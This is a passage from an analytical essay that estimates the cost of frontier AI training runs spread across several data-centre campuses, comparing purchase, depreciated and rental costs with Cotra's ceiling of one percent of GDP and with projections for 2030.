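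A spending ceiling can't apply to each campus separately, because a developer could then divide a $400 billion run between two sites and stay below a $310 billion ceiling at both. Doing this to avoid the ceiling would be structuring. A company that uses two campuses because neither has enough power alone is not structuring if it reports the total spending.

### The test that fits the spending ceiling

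Cotra's ceiling excludes the four-fifths of a project's budget that goes to other expenses, such as data and smaller experiments. Comparing a whole project with the ceiling would count those expenses twice, so the project test doesn't suit this ceiling. A whole project should be compared with the 5 percent of GDP from which Cotra started.

The weights test comes closest to what she meant by the final run, but it should also count rollouts. They are not on her list of other expenses, and the model in training generates them during the run. AlphaStar, one of her examples, learned largely by reinforcement learning, so her idea of a final run was not limited to pretraining. Her ceiling is therefore best read as covering weight updates and rollouts, with synthetic data among the project's other expenses. On this reading, the imaginary model's final run comes to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

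The case for a wider count rests on how training has changed since 2020. Reinforcement learning and data generation now take much of the computation that older forecasts assigned to pretraining. A developer could spend ten times as much on generating and filtering data to shorten the final training. Under the weights test, the run would then cost less even though the model cost more overall. A forecaster who tracked only the cost of such runs would overestimate how far developers were from their spending limit.

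The size of this change is uncertain. Epoch AI expects a developer with 10 gigawatts to use much of its capacity for generating data and rollouts. INTELLECT-2 supports this for rollouts, but the model is small by frontier standards, and its ratio covers only reinforcement learning, not the earlier pretraining. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that reinforcement learning was a new paradigm that "we don't understand as well". Leading developers publish little about how they divide their computation.

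A similar argument for the project test is that the price of a run is a poor measure of what the developer paid to improve a model if experiments with better training methods improve it more than a longer final run would. This is a reason to forecast the spending of whole projects and compare it with a limit for whole projects, but not to add the cost of the experiments to the cost of the run.

A forecaster who counts more of a project's work as part of the run should also recalculate the run's ceiling. Suppose computation is the imaginary project's only expense, and the project may cost up to 5 percent of GDP. Weight updates alone make up 11 percent of its computation, so their ceiling is 0.55 percent of GDP. Including rollouts raises the share to 17 percent and the ceiling to 0.86 percent. Including synthetic data as well raises them to 20 percent and 1 percent. The run's cost and ceiling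 rise together, so the run gets no closer to its limit. It appears to get closer only if the forecaster adds the extra work to the run's cost but leaves the ceiling unchanged.

### Why a cable does not settle the matter

Two sites can contribute to one training run without any cable between them. A model of 25 trillion weights takes up 50 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, which fits on a few large hard drives. A courier could take the drives from Wisconsin to Georgia, where another campus could begin reinforcement learning the next day. Synthetic data can be shipped the same way, since the 700 trillion tokens that such a model might train on would fill only about a hundred drives at 4 bytes per token.

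A cable between two sites does not make them part of the same run, since they may use it for unrelated jobs or hardly at all. According to Transformer, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres. He took Microsoft's and OpenAI's actions as a sign that they had worked out how to train across several sites. The spending makes joint training more plausible, but a company might also want the fibre for sending out rollout jobs, moving data or serving customers.

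A physical link is neither necessary nor sufficient for work at two sites to count as one run. To decide how many of Microsoft's campuses to count towards a model's training run, an outsider would need to know what each campus computed and whether the results went into that model.

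## Purchase price, depreciation and rent as measures of a run's cost

Once an observer has decided which campuses belong to a run, they can reasonably measure its cost by purchase price, depreciation or rent, and the highest figure can be almost twenty times the lowest. These differences matter for a run as large as Epoch AI's 100-day, 10-gigawatt one.

### One run priced three ways

The purchase cost is the full price of everything the run uses:

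purchase cost = chips + buildings + network

Epoch AI assumes that the run's 23 sites hold about 51,000 Nvidia GB200 racks, at about $3 million each, or roughly $150 billion in total. The buildings cost another $90 billion and the fibre network $0.4 billion, so the purchase cost is about $240 billion. The developer, or somebody acting for it, has to raise this sum before training can begin.

The depreciated cost includes only the part of the equipment's life that the run uses up:

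depreciated cost = price × (days of the run ÷ days of useful life) + electricity + operation

Chips and buildings need separate calculations because buildings last much longer. Suppose the racks stay useful for four years and the buildings for fifteen, electricity costs $60 per megawatt-hour, and the sites draw full power throughout. Then

racks = $150 billion × 100 ÷ 1,460 = $10.3 billion

buildings = $90 billion × 100 ÷ 5,475 = $1.6 billion

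electricity = 10,000 megawatts × 2,400 hours × $60 = $1.4 billion

The total is about $13 billion. Staff, repairs and taxes would add perhaps $0.6 billion, based on Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of operating costs. The depreciated cost helps an owner judge whether a model's revenue covers what its training used up.

The rental cost needs no assumption about how long anything lasts:

rental cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

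The racks hold 3.7 million GPUs, which provide 8.9 billion chip-hours in 100 days. At $3 per chip-hour, a developer that owns no chips would pay about $27 billion in rent. An owner gives up roughly the same amount by training a model instead of renting the chips out.

The rent is twice the depreciated cost of $1.50 per chip-hour. The difference has to cover the landlord's profit, the hours when nobody rents the chips, and the cost of capital, which simple depreciation ignores. If investors expect a return of 6 percent a year, tying up $240 billion for 100 days costs $3.9 billion.

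A developer could not rent this many chips for 100 days at the market price. Epoch AI calculated that the cluster would have about as much computing power as all the AI chips deployed in October 2025. A cloud company would have to build most of it for the customer, and would probably ask for a commitment of several years. Anthropic already has five-year equipment leases for Google's AI chips (TPUs), according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At $3 an hour, three years would cost $292 billion, more than buying everything outright. The rent for 100 days is still a fair price for the work, but a customer might have to commit to paying ten times as much.

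### What Cottier and colleagues found

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) gave the standard early treatment of these measures in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. They collected 142 hardware prices and studied models that were among the ten largest by training computation when they came out. For GPT-4, the most expensive model in the study, they estimated a purchase cost of $800 million and a depreciated cost, including electricity, of $40 million. The purchase cost is 20 times the depreciated cost, close to the ratio of 18 in the 10-gigawatt example.

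They did not choose a fixed lifetime for chips. They assumed instead that a chip loses value as newer chips offer more computation per dollar, at a rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year:

value after *t* years = purchase price × 10^(−0.14*t*)

At this rate, a chip loses 28 percent of its value in the first year and half of it in a little over two years. New racks worth $150 billion would lose $12.7 billion during a 100-day run, compared with $10.3 billion under the four-year assumption. If the racks were two years old, they would be worth $79 billion at the start of the run and lose $6.7 billion. A developer can therefore make a run look cheaper by using older equipment, though its original price hasn't changed.

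Cottier and colleagues usually based their rental estimates on the price for a three-year commitment, because large customers negotiate discounts. Their rental estimates were about twice their depreciated ones on average. They recommended depreciated cost for individual frontier models, since developers usually owned their chips or rented them privately for less than the public price.

Depreciated cost and rental cost grew at similar rates, though the cost of any one model depends a good deal on which measure is used. Depreciated cost rose by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9, and rental cost rose by a factor of 2.5. If depreciated cost kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, the most expensive run would reach $1 billion on that measure by the start of 2027.

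The individual estimates are rough. For models trained on GPUs, the 90 percent interval for depreciated cost runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central figure, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. Purchase cost is easier to estimate because it doesn't depend on the number of chip-hours, and its interval runs from half to twice the central figure.

Cottier and colleagues could check their estimates against only two models whose developers had reported both costs and computing time. Meta's OPT-175B ran for 793.5 hours at a reported $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the depreciation method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, a model from an international research project, dividing the project's grant in proportion to energy use gives about $1.2 million for the final run. The rental method gave $2 million and the depreciation method $0.8 million. The depreciation method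 was too low both times, which is a reason to treat its estimate as the bottom of the range, although two small models from 2022 don't prove that it is always too low.

The study also leaves out the data-centre buildings. In the 10-gigawatt example, buildings make up 12 percent of the depreciated cost but more than a third of the purchase cost, so the omission matters most when estimating how much money a developer must raise.

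### Estimates for newer models

Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is the most detailed for a later model. The run took about 246 million hours on H100 GPUs, which would have cost around $490 million at rents of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. Depreciation of the chips plus electricity also came to $490 million. Both methods use the same estimate of GPU hours, which is uncertain because xAI's public statements were vague, so the matching results do not confirm the total.

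Rents appear to have fallen close to the owner's cost. If electricity cost about $40 million, the hardware lost around $1.80 in value for every hour of training, nearly as much as the rent. Cottier and colleagues' rule that rent is twice the depreciated cost may therefore not hold for every chip or year.

An outsider who knows only a run's total computation can still estimate its rent. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the formula

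rental cost = FLOP ÷ (FLOP per chip-hour) × price per chip-hour

where the FLOP per chip-hour depend on the chip's rated speed and the share of it that the developer achieves. They assume H800 GPUs, a version of the H100, at $1.50 to $3 an hour, and 15 to 35 percent of the rated speed in pretraining. On these assumptions, a pretraining run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs between $120 million and $560 million. They assume a much lower share for reinforcement learning, so a run with many rollouts costs more for the same number of operations.

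OpenAI rented nearly all its computing in 2024, so rent was its actual cost. Denain and Wu estimate that it spent about $500 million on the final runs of released models, including GPT-4.5, or 9.6 percent of its spending on research computing. The shares were 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. Cottier and colleagues had assumed that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times the computation of its final run. That range now looks too low, although OpenAI's total also covers research for later models.

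The record cost of a single training run has risen more slowly than the earlier trend implied. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts this record using Epoch AI's database, measuring depreciated cost in 2023 dollars. By July 2026 the record was about $400 million, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. Had it kept growing by the earlier factor of 2.4 a year, it would have reached about $740 million.

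Secrecy could explain the gap, since nobody can add a run to the database without some idea of its size. But some developers also chose smaller final runs. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final run used less computation than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost only "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, according to a company statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog.

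According to its accounts, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers. No run that took place entirely within those six months can have cost more than the remaining $6.6 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. If final runs took the same share of this as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, together they cost between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion.

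Wallstreetcn's *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时* quotes a much higher figure from Cisco's president, Jeetu Patel, who said that a frontier model now costs $3 billion to $5 billion to train. The article gives no method for the estimate. At Anthropic, one such run would have taken between half and three-quarters of the $6.6 billion. The figure is more plausible as the cost of a whole project than as the rent for a final run.

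### What a fully equipped gigawatt costs in 2026

The example's $240 billion uses 2025 prices. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre now costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to a May 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The up-front cost covers land, buildings, electrical substations, servers and networks. Epoch AI's estimates for the Fairwater campuses also come to about $38 billion per gigawatt.

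Other estimates range from $24 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, partly because some count a site's total power and others only the power used by computing hardware. The 10 gigawatts in the example include cooling and other overheads, which leaves about 7.4 gigawatts for computing hardware. The purchase cost is therefore $24 billion per gigawatt of total power but $32 billion per gigawatt of computing hardware. Epoch AI's newer figure is per gigawatt of computing hardware, so the like-for-like increase is from $32 billion to $38 billion.

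Estimates of the price of a rack also differ. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the investment firm Bernstein put the computing hardware in a GB200 rack at $3.4 million and the infrastructure around it at $2.5 million, which gave $35 billion per gigawatt. A marketing page from NVIDIA uses a GB200 system costing $5 million as an example. At that price, the racks in the 10-gigawatt run would cost $255 billion instead of about $150 billion. NVIDIA's figure is weaker evidence than a breakdown by component because it is a round number in an advertisement for high returns, but it may include equipment that the lower prices leave out.

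Newer chips raise the cost per gigawatt further. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, expects a gigawatt of Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. About $32 billion of this would pay for 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each. In 2025, Nvidia put the cost at $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, and Bernstein thought it was probably referring to future chips.

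| Estimate | System | What the gigawatt covers | Cost per gigawatt ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | GB200 | All power, including cooling | 24 |
| The same estimate | GB200 | Computing hardware only | 32 |
| Bernstein, 2025 | GB200 | Not specified | 35 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | GB200 | Computing hardware only | 38 |
| Foxconn | Vera Rubin | Not specified | up to 47 |
| Nvidia, 2025 | Probably later systems | Not specified | 50–60 |

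A run can cost less on a system with a higher price per gigawatt. If a new system costs 25 percent more per gigawatt but does twice as much computing per gigawatt, a run of a given size needs half as many gigawatts, and its purchase cost falls by more than a third. The price per gigawatt is a good guide to the cost of a campus, but estimating the cost of a run also requires knowing how much computing each gigawatt provides.

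At Epoch AI's 2026 price, the purchase cost of the 10-gigawatt run becomes

7.4 gigawatts × $38 billion = $281 billion

For the depreciated cost, Epoch AI gives a full yearly cost of $8.5 million per megawatt of computing hardware. This includes electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $83 per megawatt-hour, as well as repairs, taxes and the cost of capital. The run's share is

7,400 megawatts × $8.5 million × 100 ÷ 365 = $17 billion

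Most of the increase from $13 billion comes from including the cost of capital, which the simple formula leaves out.

The new figure also gives a better estimate of what a landlord has to charge. Seventeen billion dollars for 8.9 billion chip-hours is about $1.94 per chip-hour. A landlord charging $3 an hour would break even if the chips were rented out about 65 percent of the time.

Current rents for GB200 chips are harder to establish. Each of these GPUs has about two and a half times the rated speed of an H100, so scaling the H100 rents in the Grok 4 estimate by speed gives $4.80 to $5.60 an hour, or $43 billion to $49 billion for the run. That is probably too high, because customers move to a new generation partly to get more computation per dollar. The original $3 an hour remains a reasonable middle value, though the run's cost could be several billion dollars higher or lower than it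 implies.

### How long AI chips stay useful

The racks' lifetime affects the depreciated cost more than electricity or buildings do. In Epoch AI's model, a gigawatt costs about $13 billion a year if computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. The depreciated cost of the 10-gigawatt run is therefore $26 billion with the three-year lifetime and $14 billion with the seven-year one.

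Physical failure only partly determines a GPU's useful life. About 9 percent of GPUs fail each year, according to David Bader, a data scientist quoted in *How long can Big Tech’s AI bet really last?* (2025). At that rate, 69 percent would still work after four years and about half after seven. Cottier and colleagues found one or two failures a week in the cluster of 384 GPUs that trained BLOOM. If every failure had destroyed a chip, the average lifetime could have been as short as 3.7 years, but manufacturers replace many faulty parts under warranty.

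*On GPU Depreciation*, by ornncompute, cites retirement dates from Microsoft's Azure, which kept three types of Nvidia GPU launched between 2014 and 2016 in use until 2023, a service life of seven to nine years. The V100, whose rent Cotra used in her 2020 forecast, lasted about seven and a half years. These dates show that somebody was still willing to use the chips, but not what they paid, and a chip that runs for eight years can earn most of its money in the first three.

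Chips lose value mainly because better ones appear. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), reports that Nvidia's GB200 runs trained models four to five times as fast as the H100. The post argues that AI chips stay useful for much less time than companies take to depreciate them. CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* adds that an old chip is worth almost nothing once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output can earn.

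When Epoch AI estimated the cost of Grok 4, an H100 rented for far more than the cost of its electricity. The run used about 1.26 kilowatt-hours per GPU-hour, including cooling, which costs about 11 cents at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. A rent of $1.90 per GPU-hour would have to fall by more than 90 percent before it covered only electricity. A company short of power might retire a working H100 sooner, because a newer chip would do more with the same megawatts, but the old chip might be worth something to a company with electricity to spare.

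The depreciation periods companies use in their accounts are a compromise between these views. By 2023, the three largest cloud companies had all adopted six years for their servers, according to theCUBE Research, although they did so before the large build-out of AI chips. Smaller clouds that specialise in AI use four to five years, according to SiliconANGLE. Amazon reportedly cut its period for AI servers from six years to five in January 2025, but the source, *GPU Useful Life*, is a web page with no named author.

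Companies have an incentive to assume a long life for their hardware, because it raises the profits they report now. The investor Michael Burry estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, while the research firm Alpine Macro called such fears overstated, according to Fortune (2025). Foxconn has less stake in its customers' reported profits, though it does want them to buy servers. It expects yearly depreciation at a Vera Rubin site to be six times the $1.3 billion power bill, or $7.8 billion. That implies a life of a little over four years if the figure covers only the racks, or six years if it covers the whole site.

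Much of the disagreement is about what the chips are useful for. Bader gives them 18 to 24 months for training and then another five years for inference. SiliconANGLE similarly describes two years of training, two of serving users in real time, and two of less urgent work. The example's four-year assumption therefore seems reasonable for the chips' whole economic life, while a two-year life is reasonable only if their later work is worth very little.

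### When depreciated cost approaches purchase cost

The ratio of depreciated cost to purchase cost depends mostly on how much of the equipment's life the run uses. The table uses the original prices again and changes one or two assumptions at a time. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and the last column compares the total with the purchase cost of $240 billion.

| Assumption | Racks | Buildings | Electricity | Total | Share of purchase cost |
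|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original example | 10 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 6% |
| Racks last two years | 21 | 2 | 1 | 24 | 10% |
| Sites idle for 50 days before and 50 days after | 21 | 3 | 1 | 25 | 11% |
| Run lasts a year | 38 | 6 | 5 | 49 | 20% |
| Run lasts a year and racks last two | 75 | 6 | 5 | 86 | 36% |
| Racks have no use after the run | 150 | 2 | 1 | 153 | 64% |
| Racks and buildings have no use after the run | 150 | 90 | 1 | 241 | 101% |

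Idle time belongs in the run's cost only if the run causes it. A developer might install racks in stages and leave the first ones idle until all 23 sites are ready. The cost of that idle time is then part of the cost of a single large run. If the developer can use the early racks for experiments or customers in the meantime, the cost of the racks during that period should be assigned to that work.

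A year-long run costs more here because the same cluster does 3.65 times as much computing. If the developer spread the original computation over a year, it would need only 2.7 gigawatts. The depreciated cost would remain about $13 billion, but the purchase cost would fall from $240 billion to $66 billion. A developer that can wait therefore has to raise much less money.

The depreciated cost comes close to the purchase cost only when the equipment has no later use. The lack of a resale market alone wouldn't cause this, since the owner could keep the chips and run its own models on them. But an owner that wanted to sell might struggle to find buyers for 3.7 million GPUs at once, and the extra supply would lower the price of other owners' GPUs.

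For now, demand for used capacity looks strong. Anthropic told investors in its 2026 filing that customers consistently wanted more computing than it could supply, and Microsoft plans to use its linked campuses for inference after training. Chips would be more likely to have no second use if demand for AI fell sharply, or if a developer built far more capacity for one run than its customers could later use. The full $240 billion would then be the right measure of the run's cost, though the developer might not know this until the run was over.

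## How close multi-campus runs come to the ceiling, and whether it still limits them

A simple argument from the $240 billion purchase cost of the 10-gigawatt run is that training is nearing Cotra's ceiling of one percent of GDP. The largest runs will need several linked campuses, and a run costs as much as all the campuses it uses. At tens of billions of dollars per gigawatt, a run of about 10 gigawatts costs nearly one percent of US GDP, so spending can't grow much beyond that.

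The arithmetic is correct: $240 billion is about 0.8 percent of a $31 trillion GDP. The weak step is counting the full price of the campuses as the cost of one run.

### The same runs as shares of GDP

The table gives the cost of a 100-day run under all three measures. The 5-gigawatt network is half of the 10-gigawatt one. The Fairwater row starts from Epoch AI's estimate of $38.1 billion for the two sites as they stand, about two-thirds of it for computing hardware. It uses the same lifetimes, electricity price and rent as the larger example. The two sites draw about 1.4 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads.

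| 100-day run on | Purchase cost | Depreciated cost | Rental cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both Fairwater sites | $38 billion (0.12%) | $2.2 billion (0.007%) | $3.5 billion (0.01%) |
| A 5 GW network | $120 billion (0.4%) | $7 billion (0.02%) | $13 billion (0.04%) |
| A 10 GW network | $240 billion (0.8%) | $13 billion (0.04%) | $27 billion (0.09%) |

Only the purchase cost of the 10-gigawatt network comes close to the ceiling. A run that filled both Fairwater sites would be far below it on any measure. If Microsoft finishes the Wisconsin campus in 2028, as Epoch AI projects, the two sites will have cost about $110 billion, or 0.35 percent of GDP.

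The cost per gigawatt is the least uncertain part of the argument, but it is easy to misapply. The typical figure of $44 billion is per gigawatt of server power, while Epoch AI puts the cost per gigawatt of total power nearer $30 billion. A network with 10 gigawatts of total power would therefore cost about $300 billion, or just under one percent of GDP. Using the $44 billion figure instead would give $440 billion and lead to the wrong conclusion that the run had passed the ceiling.

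The ceiling rises as the economy grows. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), current-dollar GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2 percent in that quarter. A year of growth at that rate would raise the ceiling by about $19 billion, more than the depreciated cost of the 10-gigawatt run.

At the example's prices, the size of network that brings a 100-day run to the ceiling is

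10 gigawatts × $310 billion ÷ cost of the 10-gigawatt run

This gives about 13 gigawatts by purchase cost, 120 by rent and 230 by depreciation.

Nobody has close to 120 gigawatts of AI data centres. The 99 sites that Epoch AI covers have a combined 15.7 gigawatts for computing hardware, or roughly 19 to 24 gigawatts with overheads, and they belong to many companies. *Scaling Intelligence*, a white paper by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), found that more than 100 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide was plausible by 2030.

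One developer could use only part of that for a single run. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI guessed that the company with the most AI capacity might hold a third of the US total and devote 80 percent of its share to one run, or about 26 percent of the total. On that assumption, a 120-gigawatt run would require about 460 gigawatts of US AI capacity. For comparison, all US power plants generated an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023.

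Longer runs reach the ceiling on smaller networks. A year-long run would reach it with about 32 gigawatts if cost is measured by rent, or 63 if it is measured by depreciation. In the 2024 study, Epoch AI thought runs were unlikely to last more than a year, because developers would want to start again with better algorithms. It also estimated that a US network could supply between 2 and 45 gigawatts to one run by 2030. A year-long run at the top of that range would cost about 1.4 percent of GDP in rent, so a run could in principle reach the ceiling by 2030, but only with an extreme combination of size and length.

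### Do the largest runs need several campuses?

There is good evidence that developers can link distant sites, although nobody has named a model that trained across both Fairwater campuses. They will have to link sites if a run needs more power than one campus can get. The 2024 study put the limit for a single campus in 2030 at 2 to 5 gigawatts. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's ranking, in Wisconsin, would draw about 3 gigawatts when finished, including overheads. A 4-gigawatt run might therefore fit on one campus in 2030, but a 10-gigawatt run almost certainly would not, unless a site like the one Crusoe has designed in Wyoming reaches full size much sooner than expected.

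A 10-gigawatt network would be hard to assemble because rivals would have to pool their largest sites. It would need about 7.4 gigawatts for computing hardware, and the four largest planned sites in the ranking would have 7.6 gigawatts in total. Those sites are Microsoft's in Wisconsin, Amazon and Anthropic's in Indiana, OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico and Meta's Hyperion. The ranking includes planned sites only once construction has started, so it may miss some that could open by 2030.

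The number of campuses has almost no effect on the cost. In the 10-gigawatt example, the fibre and switches account for $0.4 billion of the $240 billion. A single campus with the same chips would cost about as much as 23 smaller ones, and a run on it would be just as close to the ceiling. The argument that runs are nearing the ceiling therefore holds only if runs reach about 10 gigawatts, wherever the chips are. Using multiple campuses matters only because it may be the easiest way to get that much power.

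### Charging one run for whole campuses

Linked campuses seldom serve only one customer. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI would be one of the Atlanta site's biggest users, alongside the French developer Mistral AI and Elon Musk's xAI. It said Microsoft would also keep some of the site's capacity to train its own models. If OpenAI trained a model on half of the Atlanta campus while the others used the rest, counting the whole campus toward the cost of its run would include chips its competitors were using.

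A company with a campus to itself still uses it for other work. *Scaling Intelligence* reports that AI's power demand splits about equally between training, experiments and inference. If a run used a third of the two Fairwater sites, the equipment it used would have cost about $13 billion. If it used 80 percent, which is possible at the start of a very large run according to the 2024 study, the equipment would have cost $30 billion. Both figures are purchase costs, so sharing the chips lowers the run's cost even before accounting for how long it lasts.

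The length of the run makes a bigger difference. Racks that last four years can carry out fourteen 100-day runs one after another. If each run were charged the full price of the network, the fourteen would total $3.4 trillion, although the developer had spent $240 billion on equipment. The developer could charge the whole price to one run and nothing to the other thirteen, but then a model's cost would depend on whether it was trained first.

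### The case for purchase cost

Purchase cost is still the right figure for some questions. If investors refuse to provide the whole $240 billion up front, the run can't happen, however low its cost after depreciation. Estimates based on rent or depreciation don't reflect this financial limit. Epoch AI's *Scaling Intelligence* names growth in computation as the main uncertainty in its projections, especially after 2030, partly because the up-front costs of frontier models will reach or exceed hundreds of billions of dollars.

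However, there is little reason to put that limit at one percent of GDP. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's plan to spend up to $500 billion on Stargate over four years. OpenAI may not spend all of it, but the full sum would be 1.6 percent of one year's GDP, which would exceed Cotra's ceiling if that ceiling applied to campus purchases. Investors can consider sums like this because the sites will train many models and serve paying customers.

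Fast-ageing chips also justify charging more of the price to the first run, but ageing alone doesn't bring the cost near the ceiling. In the 10-gigawatt example, the depreciated cost is 0.08 percent of GDP if the racks last only two years, and about half a percent if they are worthless on the day the run ends.

The full $240 billion is the right cost if a developer builds the network for one model and has no use for it afterwards. A government might do this for a secret project whose chips it could not rent out. But if the run succeeded, the government would presumably want to run many copies of the model, and the chips that trained it would be an obvious choice for that. An investor should consider that the run might fail or that demand for AI might collapse, but the normal cost of a run should not be based on those outcomes.

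### Campuses and the budget for a whole project

The totals for the Manhattan Project and Apollo included the plants and equipment they bought, so a developer that buys campuses should compare their price with Cotra's budget for a whole project. That budget is 5 percent of GDP over five years, or about $1.55 trillion today.

The 10-gigawatt network would cost 15 percent of the spending ceiling. A network of about 65 gigawatts would reach the ceiling, leaving nothing for staff or data. The yearly rate of spending isn't a problem either, since the budget allows $310 billion a year, enough to buy the 10-gigawatt network within a year.

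This comparison also avoids charging the final run for other work, since the project's experiments can run on the same campuses.

The result depends on the size of the project budget, and Hadshar would allow a smaller one than Cotra. A project the size of the Manhattan Project, at 1.7 percent of GDP, would have about $530 billion. The 10-gigawatt network would use nearly half of that. At Epoch AI's 2026 prices, a 16-gigawatt network would cost $450 billion, or 85 percent of the budget. Anyone who doubts that a developer will spend a larger share of GDP than the Manhattan Project did therefore has good reason to think that campus purchases could limit runs by the early 2030s. This follows from the smaller project budget, even if the campuses aren't charged to the final run.

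### More power does not mean more money

Linking campuses eases the limit on how much power a developer can use for one run, but it doesn't directly change how much the developer will pay. Suppose a developer will pay $15 billion to rent chips for a 100-day run, enough for about 5.6 gigawatts at $3 per chip-hour. If its largest campus has only 2 gigawatts, power limits the run, and linking other campuses lets the developer spend the rest of its budget. If its largest campus has 6 gigawatts, the budget limits the run, and linking makes no difference.

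The spending ceiling could hardly matter as long as every run had to fit on one campus. At 5 gigawatts, the top of the range for a single campus in 2030, a 100-day run would cost $13 billion in rent, so power would limit it to about a twenty-third of the ceiling. At 45 gigawatts, the 2024 study's upper estimate for a network, the rent would be $120 billion, or 0.4 percent of GDP. Linking campuses makes the ceiling more relevant by removing the much lower limit set by one campus's power, without lowering the ceiling itself.

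A developer with enough money can also overcome the power limit by building new power supply. Epoch AI estimated in its 2024 study that by 2030 the infrastructure to power the GPUs would cost about 40 percent as much as the GPUs themselves, and that a developer could build it from natural gas or solar power within three to five years. At that ratio, powering the racks in the 10-gigawatt example would add as much as $60 billion to their purchase cost. A fibre network that reached enough spare capacity at existing power plants would cost less than one percent of that. In this case, linking the sites would be cheaper than building new power for one giant campus, and would leave the run slightly further below the spending ceiling.

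### Projections for 2030 and Cotra's spending path

Pilz and colleagues collected data on 500 AI supercomputers, which they defined as systems on a single campus. Since 2019, the hardware cost of the leading system had grown by a factor of 1.9 a year, and its power had doubled each year. They extended these trends from xAI's Colossus, which had $7 billion of hardware and used 300 megawatts in March 2025, and projected a system with $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts by June 2030. The building would add about $90 billion. The total of $290 billion is 0.94 percent of today's GDP and is perhaps the best-documented figure for arguing that the ceiling is near.

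The largest sites have so far grown slightly faster than the extrapolation, which gives 600 megawatts for June 2026 and 1 gigawatt for June 2027. In November 2026 the Epoch AI ranking already included a site with 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware. Plans for 2028 are close to the extrapolated 2 gigawatts. Reaching 9 gigawatts two years later is much less certain, because it would take a campus about three times as large as any in the ranking. Pilz and colleagues expected power to be the main constraint and thought companies might respond by spreading runs over several sites.

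*Scaling Intelligence* forecasts the power demand of training runs rather than sites. It divides the growth in training computation, 4 to 5 times a year, by improvements in chips' energy efficiency and by the growth in run length. On this projection, power demand grows 2.2 to 2.9 times a year and reaches 4 to 16 gigawatts for the largest runs in 2030. Epoch AI cautions that such growth may not be feasible, especially at the upper end.

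Cotra's spending path, which starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, gives $5.7 billion for 2030. The table compares this with the cost of renting chips for a 100-day run at each projected size, still at $3 per chip-hour. The 6-gigawatt figure is the 2024 study's estimate for a 2030 run that follows the trend.

| Projection for 2030 | Power (GW) | Rent ($ billion) | Share of today's GDP | Multiple of Cotra's path |
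|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *Scaling Intelligence*, low | 4 | 11 | 0.03% | 1.9 |
| *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* | 6 | 16 | 0.05% | 2.8 |
| Pilz and colleagues | 9 | 24 | 0.08% | 4.2 |
| *Scaling Intelligence*, high | 16 | 43 | 0.14% | 7.5 |

Every projection is above Cotra's path, and none exceeds a seventh of her ceiling. Her forecast of growth could therefore prove too slow without spending getting high enough to test her estimate of the maximum. Her path is in 2020 dollars, so adjusting for inflation would somewhat narrow the gap between it and the projections.

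The rents could well be higher than in the table. Runs in 2030 may last longer than 100 days. In *Scaling Intelligence*, Epoch AI expects their length to grow by 10 to 20 percent a year, so a 100-day run in 2025 would become 160 to 250 days by 2030. Future systems will probably cost more per gigawatt too. Foxconn's estimate of up to $47 billion a gigawatt for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system is 1.5 to 2 times the price in the example, depending on whether the gigawatt includes cooling. If rent rose in proportion, a 16-gigawatt run lasting 250 days would cost between $160 billion and $210 billion, or about half to two-thirds of the ceiling. This combination is unlikely, because the highest power projections assume that runs stop getting longer and developers need more chips to finish in time.

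The projections may also be too high. As of July 2026, the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database had a depreciated cost of about $400 million. Even if renting the compute would have cost twice that, the total is less than half of the $1.7 billion on Cotra's path for that date. Spending on the largest run would have to nearly double every year from here to reach $11 billion by 2030, and grow by a factor of well over 2.5 each year to reach $43 billion. The sites are growing fast enough to support this, but developers have been using much of the new capacity for other things.

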